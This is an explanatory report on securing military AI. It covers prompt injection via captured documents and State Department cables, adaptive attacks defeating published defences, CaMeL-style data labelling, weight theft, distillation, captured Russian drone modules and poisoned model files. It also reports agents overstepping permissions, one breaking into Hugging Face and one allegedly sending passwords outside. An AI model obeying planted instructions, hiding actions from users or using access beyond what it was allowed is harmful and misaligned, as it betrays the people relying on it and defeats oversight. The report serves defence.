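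Some military tools already process text from outside the armed forces. During the war with Iran, US Transportation Command built one inside Maven that collected State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect access, bases and overflight, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. Diplomats' cables often report what foreign officials say, so a foreign government could insert a sentence of its choosing into the model's input without hacking anything.

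### A captured document

Suppose soldiers seize a laptop and an analyst asks an AI assistant to summarise a document on it. The assistant can also search the unit's files and send messages. In an attack known as prompt injection, the enemy has hidden a paragraph in the document telling any AI system that processes it to send the unit's patrol schedule to a certain address and not to mention this in the summary. If the assistant follows these instructions, it finds and sends the schedule, and gives the analyst an accurate summary of the rest of the document.

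On a closed network, a message to an outside address would fail, but the assistant might still delete a file or send the schedule to people on the network who should not have it. It might also omit a fact from the summary, which requires no tools. But the enemy has to guess what the assistant can do, and may never learn whether the attack worked.

The usual network controls do little to stop this attack because it breaks none of their rules. The analyst uploaded the document through an approved path, and a malware scanner finds no malicious code in a paragraph of plain language. If the assistant searches with the analyst's permissions, the file server receives a valid request from an authorized account. Even zero-trust checks would show the right user on a known device requesting permitted data.

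The model has no dependable way to draw the line either. Write s for the developer's standing instructions, u for the analyst's request and d for the document. The software joins them into one sequence, and the model calculates

P(next token | s, u, d; w).

A language model generates text by picking a token, adding it to the sequence and repeating. Developers can mark where outside text begins, and training can make the model less likely to act on instructions after the mark. But this is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the model's calculation enforces a rule that outside text must be treated as information and not as commands.

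### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have faced a similar problem in SQL injection, named after the language used for database commands. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever name a visitor types, the visitor can type part of a command instead, and the database will run it. A parameterised query prevents this by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database cannot run the text.

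In December 2025 a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who publishes as David C, warned colleagues against relying on the comparison with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The remedy for SQL injection works because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with few permissions tricks into using its own, greater ones. Engineers can repair ordinary confused deputies, but he expects language models to remain confusable and advises against using them where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

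His argument doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. Even if nobody can eliminate the weakness, successful attacks might be rare enough to accept for many tasks, so the test results matter.

### Training and filters against attackers who adapt

Developers have tried to make models resist hostile instructions, or to screen what goes into them and comes out. Many of these defences performed very well when their inventors tested them on fixed sets of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or against users' attempts to get forbidden answers. They tailored attacks to each defence, using a method that repeatedly proposes an attack, scores the result and revises the attack. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more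 than 90 percent of the time.

Their results for defences against prompt injection include these:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
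| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a dummy request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1 percent of the fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2 percent. Training on a list of known attacks evidently taught the model to resist only those attacks. Image models trained on fixed sets of attacks failed in the same way.

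Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a detector could not catch them without also flagging a lot of harmless text. This is a particular problem in intelligence work because captured military papers are full of orders. A filter strict enough to stop every suspicious command would probably block much of what the analyst wants to read.

The attackers in these tests had advantages that an enemy writing hostile instructions for GenAI.mil would lack. They had plenty of computing power, and the search against the filters used each detector's confidence score as feedback. However, the military's models are closely related to commercial ones, which an enemy can practise on. More than 500 people also attacked the defences by hand, often with little feedback. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while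 at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

Filters are still useful against careless attackers. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on deploying AI securely, which recommends checking and sanitising inputs to reduce the risk of prompt injection. David C is warier of blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

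### Results on newer models

Newer models resist hostile instructions better, though published figures vary widely depending on the test. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public contest with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no hint of it in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, an e-mail assistant marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary.

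The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has released several models since, so the 8.5 percent figure may not apply to the Gemini model that GenAI.mil now offers. Participants knew exactly what action they had to cause and could see the preceding conversation, so the rates are higher than an attacker without that information should expect. But participants had only one turn to succeed, and some methods worked across many scenarios and several model families.

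These rates look far lower than those of Nasr and colleagues mainly because the contest counted every attempt, including failures that preceded a success. An enemy can put hostile text in many documents. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 39 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack often resists the next. In a separate benchmark of strong attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 4.7 percent of the time after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Independent attempts would have given 38 percent after ten and 99 percent after 100. Assuming independence therefore overstates how much repeated attempts help an attacker, though they clearly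 do help.

Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better. The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8, and that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a fair sample of browser attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent at 95 percent confidence.

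A model's resistance to attack in one setting is a poor guide to its resistance in another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it controlled a computer through the screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6 percent of the time, and 57.1 percent of the time with extra safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for GPT-5.6, which resisted most attacks typed directly into a chat but did worse against those that arrived through tools and outside content. The captured document is an attack of this second kind, which is harder to stop.

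Cheaper models may be especially vulnerable to hostile instructions. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found that attacks succeeded in 19.6 percent of runs on average and in 41.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a model built for low cost. Harper quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, who is worried about a shortage of computing power and wants models of the right size for each job. Matching models to jobs makes economic sense, but a small model good enough to summarise a document may be too easy to misdirect if it also has access to files.

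Hostile instructions can also impair models that usually resist them. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed such instructions in only 8.4 percent of the INFUSE runs, but under attack it completed 52.6 percent of its assigned tasks, down from 75.0 percent. An enemy could therefore plant hostile text in a captured archive simply to make the analysts' assistant less useful.

Chinese systems are also vulnerable to hostile instructions. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) describes 14,560 attacks on the software that connects DeepSeek's models to tools. About 5.6 percent succeeded fully. Another 2.0 or 7.3 percent succeeded partly, depending on which of two automated judges assessed them, so small differences between published rates shouldn't be given much weight.

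### Taking permissions away from the model

Some injections will get through, so the more dependable defences limit what a model can do after one succeeds. The programmer Simon Willison has described the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. An injection can make an assistant with all three leak a patrol schedule, but no injection can do this if the assistant has no way to send information out.

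Least privilege for an agent therefore has to depend on what the agent has read as well as on who is using it. David C endorses a rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The enemy soldier who wrote the captured document has no right to search the unit's files or send messages on its network, so the assistant should lose its search and messaging tools before it opens the document. It can still write a summary, and the analyst can run the search herself.

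The restriction must last as long as the hostile text can influence the model. If the analyst continues the same conversation, the document is still part of the model's input, so the tools should stay off until she starts a new one. Even then, the summary isn't safe to paste into the new conversation, because the model may have carried the hostile instruction into it.

Summaries also pass from one system to another. The Transportation Command's data feeds appear on a dashboard at Central Command, according to The Vanguard USA. A person reading a dashboard, or an agent that uses it as input, may not be able to tell that one line came from an untrusted source unless the software tracks the source of each line.

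### CaMeL and the tracking of information

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, published in 2025 by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, a system that tracks where data comes from. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to split the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task from the user's request and is never given outside text. A quarantined model processes the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software connects the two and controls which actions are allowed.

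Suppose the analyst asks for a summary of the captured document together with any earlier reports on the units it names, and wants the result sent to the targeting cell. The privileged model turns this into a short program:

```
doc     = read_file("captured document")
units   = quarantined_model("list the units named", doc)
reports = search_files(units)
note    = quarantined_model("summarise", doc, reports)
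send(note, to = "targeting cell")
```

Because the steps are now fixed, the quarantined model cannot add a search for patrol schedules or a second message when it reads the hidden paragraph. At worst, it can return false text, such as an invented unit name or a misleading summary.

False text could still cause harm if it ended up in the wrong place, so the software attaches a label to every value. The label records the sources S that the value came from and the readers R who may see it. When the program combines values, their labels combine too:

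S(note) = S(doc) ∪ S(reports)

R(note) = R(doc) ∩ R(reports).

The note inherits the sources of both the document and the reports, and its permitted readers, R(note), are only the people entitled to see both. Before sending the note, the software checks that everyone in the targeting cell belongs to R(note). If not, it blocks the message or asks the analyst. The software can also check where the recipient's name came from. Here it came from the analyst's request, but if the program had taken it from the document, the name's label would show an untrusted source and the software could refuse to send the note.

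The reader rule resembles military classification, in which a paper that combines secret and unclassified paragraphs is secret as a whole. Computer scientists working for the US Air Force turned such rules into formal access models in the 1970s. CaMeL's main innovation is to apply them to each value an agent handles.

The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents on everyday office tasks such as handling e-mail, bank payments and travel bookings. CaMeL completed 77 percent of these tasks with its security guarantee in force, against 84 percent for an agent with no defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens in the median case. The loss of seven percentage points seems modest for a system that handles secrets, but the extra computing would be unwelcome on a platform already short of computing power.

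CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. It would probably hold up better because its checks are ordinary code, and the wording of a document cannot make that code skip a check. An attacker would need a bug in the code or a mistake in the rules. Someone has to write those rules for every tool, and a rule that lets the assistant message anyone in the division would protect very little.

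The guarantee covers actions and the movement of data but not the truth of the text, so the hidden paragraph could still make the summary omit a minefield. Small leaks are still possible, for example if an outsider can see how many searches the program runs and that number depends on a secret. Some tasks also don't allow a fixed plan. An analyst who tells an assistant to follow up whatever looks important wants the documents to determine the next step, which the design prevents. For such work, an assistant with read-only access and no way to send anything is probably the better choice.

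### Human approval and logs

Developers can also have a person confirm each risky step. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, the command is building agents to defend and attack networks, keeps a human in the loop for all of their work, and plans to gradually give them more autonomy.

Approval works only if the person sees what the agent is about to do. The contest run by Dziemian and colleagues required attackers to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, and they succeeded thousands of times. An approval screen should therefore take the recipient, file name and message directly from the pending command, not from the model's description, because the same injection can falsify both the command and the description.

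People stop reading approval requests when nearly all of them are harmless. If GenAI.mil's 500,000 heavy users each had to approve ten actions a day, they would face 5 million requests daily, and most users would soon approve them without reading. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending data outside the unit, deleting records or changing an entry in a target list, and to let the agent read and draft freely within its limits.

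Logs help catch injections that get past the approver. David C suggests recording the model's full inputs and outputs along with its tool calls, and investigating failed calls, since an attacker usually needs several attempts to refine an injection. An enemy who practises on a commercial model will leave fewer failed calls on the military network. But the same injected paragraph may appear in dozens of captured files, and once analysts find one copy they can search for the others.

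### Agents with accounts of their own

All of these limits depend on the agent having its own, narrower account. WIRED reported in October 2026 that an Accenture contractor had given their login to a personal Claude Code agent, which then worked with administrative access on the Pentagon's unclassified network for about two months. Unnamed sources told the magazine that the agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* adds that NIST had flagged the site for a flaw that could let attackers inject instructions into a coding agent, though there is no public evidence that anyone used it here. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without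 merit. If WIRED's report is right, no attacker would have needed to defeat the login process, because the contractor had already given the agent an administrator's permissions.

An agent may also exceed its permissions without any hostile text, as OpenAI's did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. It may find a password or an open connection and use it because it helps to finish the task. Organisations restrict their staff's access because they can't know in advance who will make a mistake, fall for a trick or turn disloyal, and the same reasoning holds for agents. A limit on the account works whatever the cause of the bad action. Agents arguably need tighter limits than people, since they act faster and many copies may share one weakness. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher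 Eubank, said "we're treating each one of these agents just like a human operator", starting with basic permissions. He added that none had yet strayed. That is encouraging about normal operation, but much weaker evidence of how the agents would behave if an opponent were writing some of what they read.

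## Theft of models and capture of the hardware that carries them

An opponent who copies a model's weights has the model permanently, and the owner can't patch that copy, log its use or cut off access to it. When an opponent instead misuses a model by hiding an instruction in a document, the owner still controls the model and can correct it. The thief may take the weights from a developer, a data centre or a captured device. An opponent can also train an imitation on a model's answers without seeing the weights.

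### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a large language model mainly gains the use of its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief avoids the training cost and escapes the developer's safeguards and monitoring.

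A stolen object detector is less useful as a tool, since a Russian detector trained to find Ukrainian vehicles won't help Ukraine much in finding Russian ones. Ukraine would want it mainly to test whether nets, paint and decoys fool it. The list of objects a detector recognises also shows what its owner means to hit. If the list included a launcher that Ukraine had kept secret, Ukraine would learn that Russia knew about it.

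### Guarding the weights file

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights and defined five security levels, each named for the attackers it should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
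| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but resists copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

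Nearly all protection against model theft and hardware capture is conventional or physical security applied to an unusually valuable file. RAND's overview lists roughly 160 measures, of which seven come under its heading for the resilience of the model itself, including adversarial training and a cap on queries per account. Most of the rest would be familiar to a bank or a weapons laboratory, such as guards, staff vetting and patching.

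RAND assumes that state attackers have tools years ahead of public knowledge, so the number of layers matters. If such an attacker has an even chance of defeating any one layer, and the layers fail independently, two layers stop 75 percent of attacks and eight stop 99.6 percent (1 − 0.5⁸). The layers are not independent if one administrator can switch off five of the eight.

Confidential computing protects the weights in a running server's memory, which ordinary encryption cannot do. The processor keeps the memory encrypted and decrypts the weights only inside a protected area. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not yet ready for production use in 2024.

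The leaks on record did not require such advanced methods. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time was irreversibly leaked, and cites reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases, the leaker appears to have received the file legitimately. Levels 1 and 2 do not cover insiders, so an armed force that stops at level 2 is still exposed to this kind of leak.

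RAND's experts disagreed most about the costly measures. Some thought model weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a tight restriction unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte language model would take a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, but users would hardly notice the limit because the model's written answers are so small.

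The same limit, one megabyte a second, barely protects a drone's detector. A detector with 10 million weights of four bytes each is a 40-megabyte file, which an attacker could copy out in 40 seconds. The owner could set a far lower limit, because the boxes and labels a detector sends take up little space, but even at one kilobyte a second the theft would take only about 11 hours. RAND wrote about models of terabyte size and assumed that their bulk would make theft easier to notice. Small military detectors lack that protection, so controls on who can open the file matter more for them.

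### The SL5 standard

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach security level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what AI companies would have to start building now to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The standard is a first draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading AI companies. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

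The draft calls for a network with no outside connections. Within it, the machines that hold the weights sit in separate enclaves, each inside a single building, and run only tested and signed code. Engineers can't type commands interactively there. The rooms have radio shielding and double-doored entrances, and at least two fully vetted people must be present. A physical cap limits how much data can leave an enclave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted disks.

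The AI chips must protect the weights even if an intruder controls the computer around them. Current commercial chips don't fully do this, and their makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Chip designs take years to change, which is one reason to publish a standard before it is finished.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote for companies close to automating AI research, but they borrowed heavily from government standards. The draft adds to NIST's general catalogue of security controls and takes its building rules from the US standards for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence. A defence laboratory that trains models on a classified network may therefore already have the walls, guards and clearances, and mainly lack the enclaves, output caps and chips. Its contractors may have much less, though Section 1513 of the 2026 US defence act, which requires a security framework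 for AI that the Pentagon buys, could narrow the gap.

The main model-specific requirement is that staff hold all incoming data in a separate area and screen it for poisoning and hostile instructions before a model can use it. Its designers trust this requirement least. According to the draft, even the best available screening is insufficient against a sophisticated attacker.

Network isolation can fail. One expert told RAND that automated tests on secret and top-secret networks detected unintended communication about 300 times a year. RAND also cites the security firm ESET, which counted 17 sets of malware, found over 15 years, that used USB devices to enter isolated networks.

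### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, the attacker chooses inputs x₁, x₂, …, records the model's answers f(xᵢ, w), and searches for weights v that

minimise the sum of D(g(xᵢ, v), f(xᵢ, w)),

where g is the attacker's model and D measures how far its answers lie from the original's. The attacker never needs w. The answers do the work that human labellers would otherwise do, which is where most of the saving comes from. Engineers call this distillation, and they use it routinely to make cheaper versions of their own models.

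Recovering a model's exact weights from its answers is much harder than building a useful imitation, which does not require them. RAND notes that researchers have extracted one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary access, but its experts' views on taking a whole model this way ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

RAND's level 3 limits the number of queries from one set of login details. This slows a lone attacker, but an organised one opens more accounts. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages 667 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user might reach in a few weeks, so a cap low enough to stop these accounts would also stop many customers.

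Defenders therefore have to look for patterns across accounts. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies in a joint advisory of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They allegedly bought access through resellers and spread requests over many accounts and cloud platforms, so no single provider could see the whole campaign. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot alone allegedly drew on 18 American models.

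Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as "a common practice" among AI companies worldwide, including American ones. Distillation is indeed common, and the agencies accept the technique as legitimate, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. They object to the scale, the breach of the companies' terms and the use of disguised accounts, and the ministry's reply does not address the accounts.

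The agencies also fear that better Chinese models will strengthen China's military and its cyberattacks. The danger to the Pentagon is indirect, because an opponent can copy much of the ability of the models on GenAI.mil from their public versions without accessing a military network. But the copy may be worse than the original. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a White House official's cautious claim that such models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost.

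According to ExecutiveGov, the advisory recommends that companies watch for unusual accounts and heavy use of cheap subscriptions, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the copied model learns less. Altering answers is a poor idea on a military system, because a hard-working analyst mistaken for a distiller would unknowingly receive slightly wrong intelligence. Suspending the account and telephoning its owner is safer.

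Just Security argues that companies' technical defences have proved insufficient and that the US government should use trade restrictions and sanctions. On a classified network, ordinary identity controls probably do more to prevent model extraction than any model-specific safeguard, because nobody can register thousands of fake users unnoticed.

### AI modules recovered in Ukraine

Ukraine has recovered AI modules from several kinds of Russian weapon. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that specialists dismantled a Shahed attack drone shot down in June 2025 and found an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for AI and video. Ukrainian intelligence had already found the same computer in Russia's V2U drone. It later reported Jetson-based modules in the Lancet drone (UNN, *The GUR confirmed "Lancet"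 debris during a Russian attack*) and in a new missile (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*, 2026).

In July 2026, a Molniya drone hit an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that neither this drone nor intact test drones had encrypted modules, so investigators could examine the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code that specified which kinds of object it would attack. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), an operator probably sends the drone towards a place such as a petrol station, and the drone then picks out an object such as a propane tank by itself.

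Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Tom's Hardware doesn't link the sheeting to the recovered code, and the idea might have come from watching the attacks. The article also doesn't report any test of whether the sheeting works. But investigators with a readable module could run such a test on the drone's own model before anyone put up the sheeting.

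Encrypting the disk would have made this much harder, and the drones' builders probably could have done it, since Nvidia's documentation explains how to do so on a Jetson Orin. They may have judged it a waste of effort on a cheap drone that normally destroys itself.

### Why network defence stops at capture

Network defence relies on the owner's computers to block unauthorised requests. Someone who captures a drone can remove its storage and read it on another computer that doesn't enforce those restrictions, even if the weights file is signed. Headquarters receives no log or alarm, and the attacker can take months.

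Headquarters can still cancel the captured device's login so that nobody can use it to enter the wider network, but this does not protect what is stored on the device. A remote order to erase itself works only if the device has a communications link. Bondar (2026) cites Ukrainian analysis that found no parts for operator communication in intercepted V2U drones, so nobody could have sent them such an order.

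The protection therefore has to be on the device. Developers can encrypt the weights file and keep the key in a separate chip, which can then make gigabytes of weights unreadable by erasing only the key (32 bytes for a 256-bit key). They can load the key shortly before launch into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. They can also have the chip erase the key when a sensor detects someone opening the case or when the mission time runs out.

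Automatic erasure is better than relying on a crew to destroy sensitive data. In 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft made an emergency landing on China's Hainan island after a collision, and its crew had not managed to destroy all the secret material on board. But an over-sensitive trigger can disable a working weapon, because a hard landing looks much like an attempt to break the case. A ground vehicle that hits a ditch could lose the detector it depends on.

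Tamper-resistant chips are hard but not impossible to open. RAND lists attacks that dissolve a chip's covering with acid, disturb its clock or voltage so that it skips instructions, or fire a laser at individual transistors. Attackers can also freeze memory chips with liquid nitrogen, which preserves a key for a while after the power is cut. RAND thinks probably only large organisations develop these skills, and state laboratories that study captured weapons are organisations of this kind.

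Anti-tamper hardware can be useful even if it only delays the enemy. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* reports that Ukrainian researchers usually need four to six months to develop a countermeasure to a captured weapon, while Russia can modify the weapon again after two or three. If anti-tamper hardware adds three months and the owner replaces the weights in that time, the enemy finishes work on a model that is no longer in use. But retraining on similar data may leave many of the same weaknesses in the new model, so replacing the weights gives less protection than this timing suggests.

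A captor can also extract information from a sealed drone that still runs by pointing its camera at a screen, showing it pictures and recording where it aims. At 30 frames a second, the drone produces about 2.6 million outputs a day, enough to train a copy of its detector or to test disguises by trial and error. Capping the number of queries would also blind the drone in combat. A better defence is a detector that will not start without a fresh key from the launch crew.

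The US-made Hornet strike drone, which Ukraine uses against Russian supply routes, may be an example of such protection. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russia captured and dismantled Hornets but did not obtain the software that makes them effective. The article doesn't explain why, but *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which draws on Russian studies of the wreckage, describes a programmable self-destruct mode that may be part of the reason. The report is weak evidence that the software was protected, because Russian engineers who had read it would have good reason to keep quiet. US soldiers began training with the Hornet in May 2026, so a drone lost in Ukraine could expose them too.

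The owner can also put less on the device. Developers can use distillation to train a small model on a large one's answers for only the few kinds of vehicle that a mission requires. A captor then gets neither the large model nor its full list of targets, but can still study the small model to find its weaknesses. The small model will probably also be less accurate on unusual views. RAND left this measure out of its security levels because there was little evidence that it works.

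### Models trained on classified data

Language models sometimes repeat their training data word for word. In 2021 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of such passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, some containing names and telephone numbers. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries.

An assistant trained on secret patrol reports might reveal their contents to a user without clearance, even one who meant no harm. Administrators can't lock a secret inside the model as they would lock a folder, because training spreads it over many weights. Training the model to refuse questions about the reports helps against casual users, but determined users have often bypassed such refusals.

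The safe rule is to label the weights as CaMeL labels a summary, by combining the restrictions on everything that went into them. With R(Dᵢ) as the permitted readers of dataset Dᵢ, the model's permitted users are

R(w) = R(D₁) ∩ R(D₂) ∩ … ∩ R(Dₙ).

This works, but it shuts out many people. An army can train a separate model for each classification level, but secret programmes also have their own compartments. Ten compartments allow 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations of permissions, and nobody will train that many models.

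For text, keeping secrets out of the weights is usually better. The assistant can instead search a document store with the user's own permissions and retrieve only what that user may see. Ordinary access control then keeps users' information separate, provided that the software clears the model's input between users.

Developers who have to train on secret material can limit what any single record contributes. Differential privacy, the standard method, adds noise during training so that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models,

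P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S),

where A is the training procedure and a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding one report raises the probability of any result by at most about 11 percent. But if the same secret appears in 100 reports, the limit becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000 times, which is no protection. Military staffs repeat important facts in report after report. The noise also costs accuracy.

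Object detectors can't look up what they need in a document store, so they have to learn from the images themselves. UNITED24 Media's *500,000 hours of Ukraine combat footage are now training the next generation* describes a secure Ukrainian platform where companies train models on millions of labelled frames without compromising sensitive operational data. The models then go to the front. A detector that returns only boxes and labels is much less likely than a language model to reproduce its training data, but anyone who captures the weights can examine them directly. If the detector's owner trained it on secret imagery and follows the rule above, every drone that carries it takes secret material where the enemy may capture it.

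## Bought-in models, software and suppliers

An armed force can store a model's weights in a tamper-resistant chip and still not know everything that went into them, because other people made most of the parts. The developer of a drone's detector might start from a public model trained on everyday photographs, then use open-source libraries and a rented cloud to fine-tune it on army footage labelled by a contractor. A conversion tool then shrinks the model to fit a small Nvidia computer, and an integrator, who may be the only supplier the army deals with, installs it in the drone.

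To measure how much software such a chain can involve, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference AI system from 48 widely used open-source projects, covering everything from data collection to serving answers. Including direct and indirect dependencies, they counted 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. A single drone needs far less software, but one bad package can be enough to compromise it. If each of the 11,508 packages independently had a one-in-100,000 chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise that year would be about 11 percent (1 − 0.99999¹¹⁵⁰⁸).

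### What a buyer can check

Ordinary supply-chain security checks where a part came from and whether anyone changed it on the way. These checks catch many problems, but a part can be harmful even if it arrives exactly as its maker sent it.

| Part | What ordinary checks can establish | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | An authorised seller, signed firmware | Tampering during design or manufacture |
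| Base model | The publisher's own file, unchanged | Backdoors, and weaknesses that anyone can study in the public copy |
| Fine-tuning data | The source, and any edits since collection | False labels or staged scenes from before collection |
| Open-source libraries | Versions, known flaws, known malware | A malicious release from the project's own build system |
| Cloud host | Who has access, how the host encrypts data | A driver change that alters the model's answers |
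| Integrator | Staff vetting, code quality | Parts that run together but no longer suit each other |

The mismatched parts in the last row are easy to overlook. Developers often fine-tune a large model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, without changing the base model. The adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no standard tool enforces this. An AI system with a mismatched part will usually keep running and give slightly worse answers, whereas conventional software often crashes. On a drone, this might mean a few more missed vehicles each week.

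Nobody can repeat a training run exactly, so Cesarano and Monperrus suggest reducing what buyers have to take on trust. Cleaning the data and converting the finished model are usually repeatable. An army that receives both the original weights and the smaller version for the drone can therefore do the conversion itself and compare hashes, leaving only the training to trust.

### Model files that run code

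Many models made with PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, come in files that use pickle, Python's built-in method of saving data. A pickle file is a short program for rebuilding the saved data, and its instructions can call almost any function on the computer. A normal file calls functions that rebuild the model's weights, but an attacker's file might run operating-system commands first and then rebuild the weights as usual. The model still works, so the engineer who loaded it notices nothing, but the attacker's code has run with the engineer's permissions on a machine that may also hold the training data. In February 2024, researchers disclosed that roughly 100 models on Hugging Face contained such code.

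The best remedy is a file format that cannot hold executable code. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, has a header with the name, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers. Some models also need their publisher's Python code to run, and the format doesn't make that code safe, so the buyer has to review it like any other code.

Scanners look for suspicious function calls in pickle files, but attackers can get around them. In 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face in deliberately broken pickle files, which Hugging Face's scanner had failed to flag. Python runs a pickle file's instructions in order, so the malicious code would run before Python reached the broken part. Recent versions of PyTorch offer stronger protection by blocking most function calls in these files by default, although researchers found a way around an earlier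 version of this protection.

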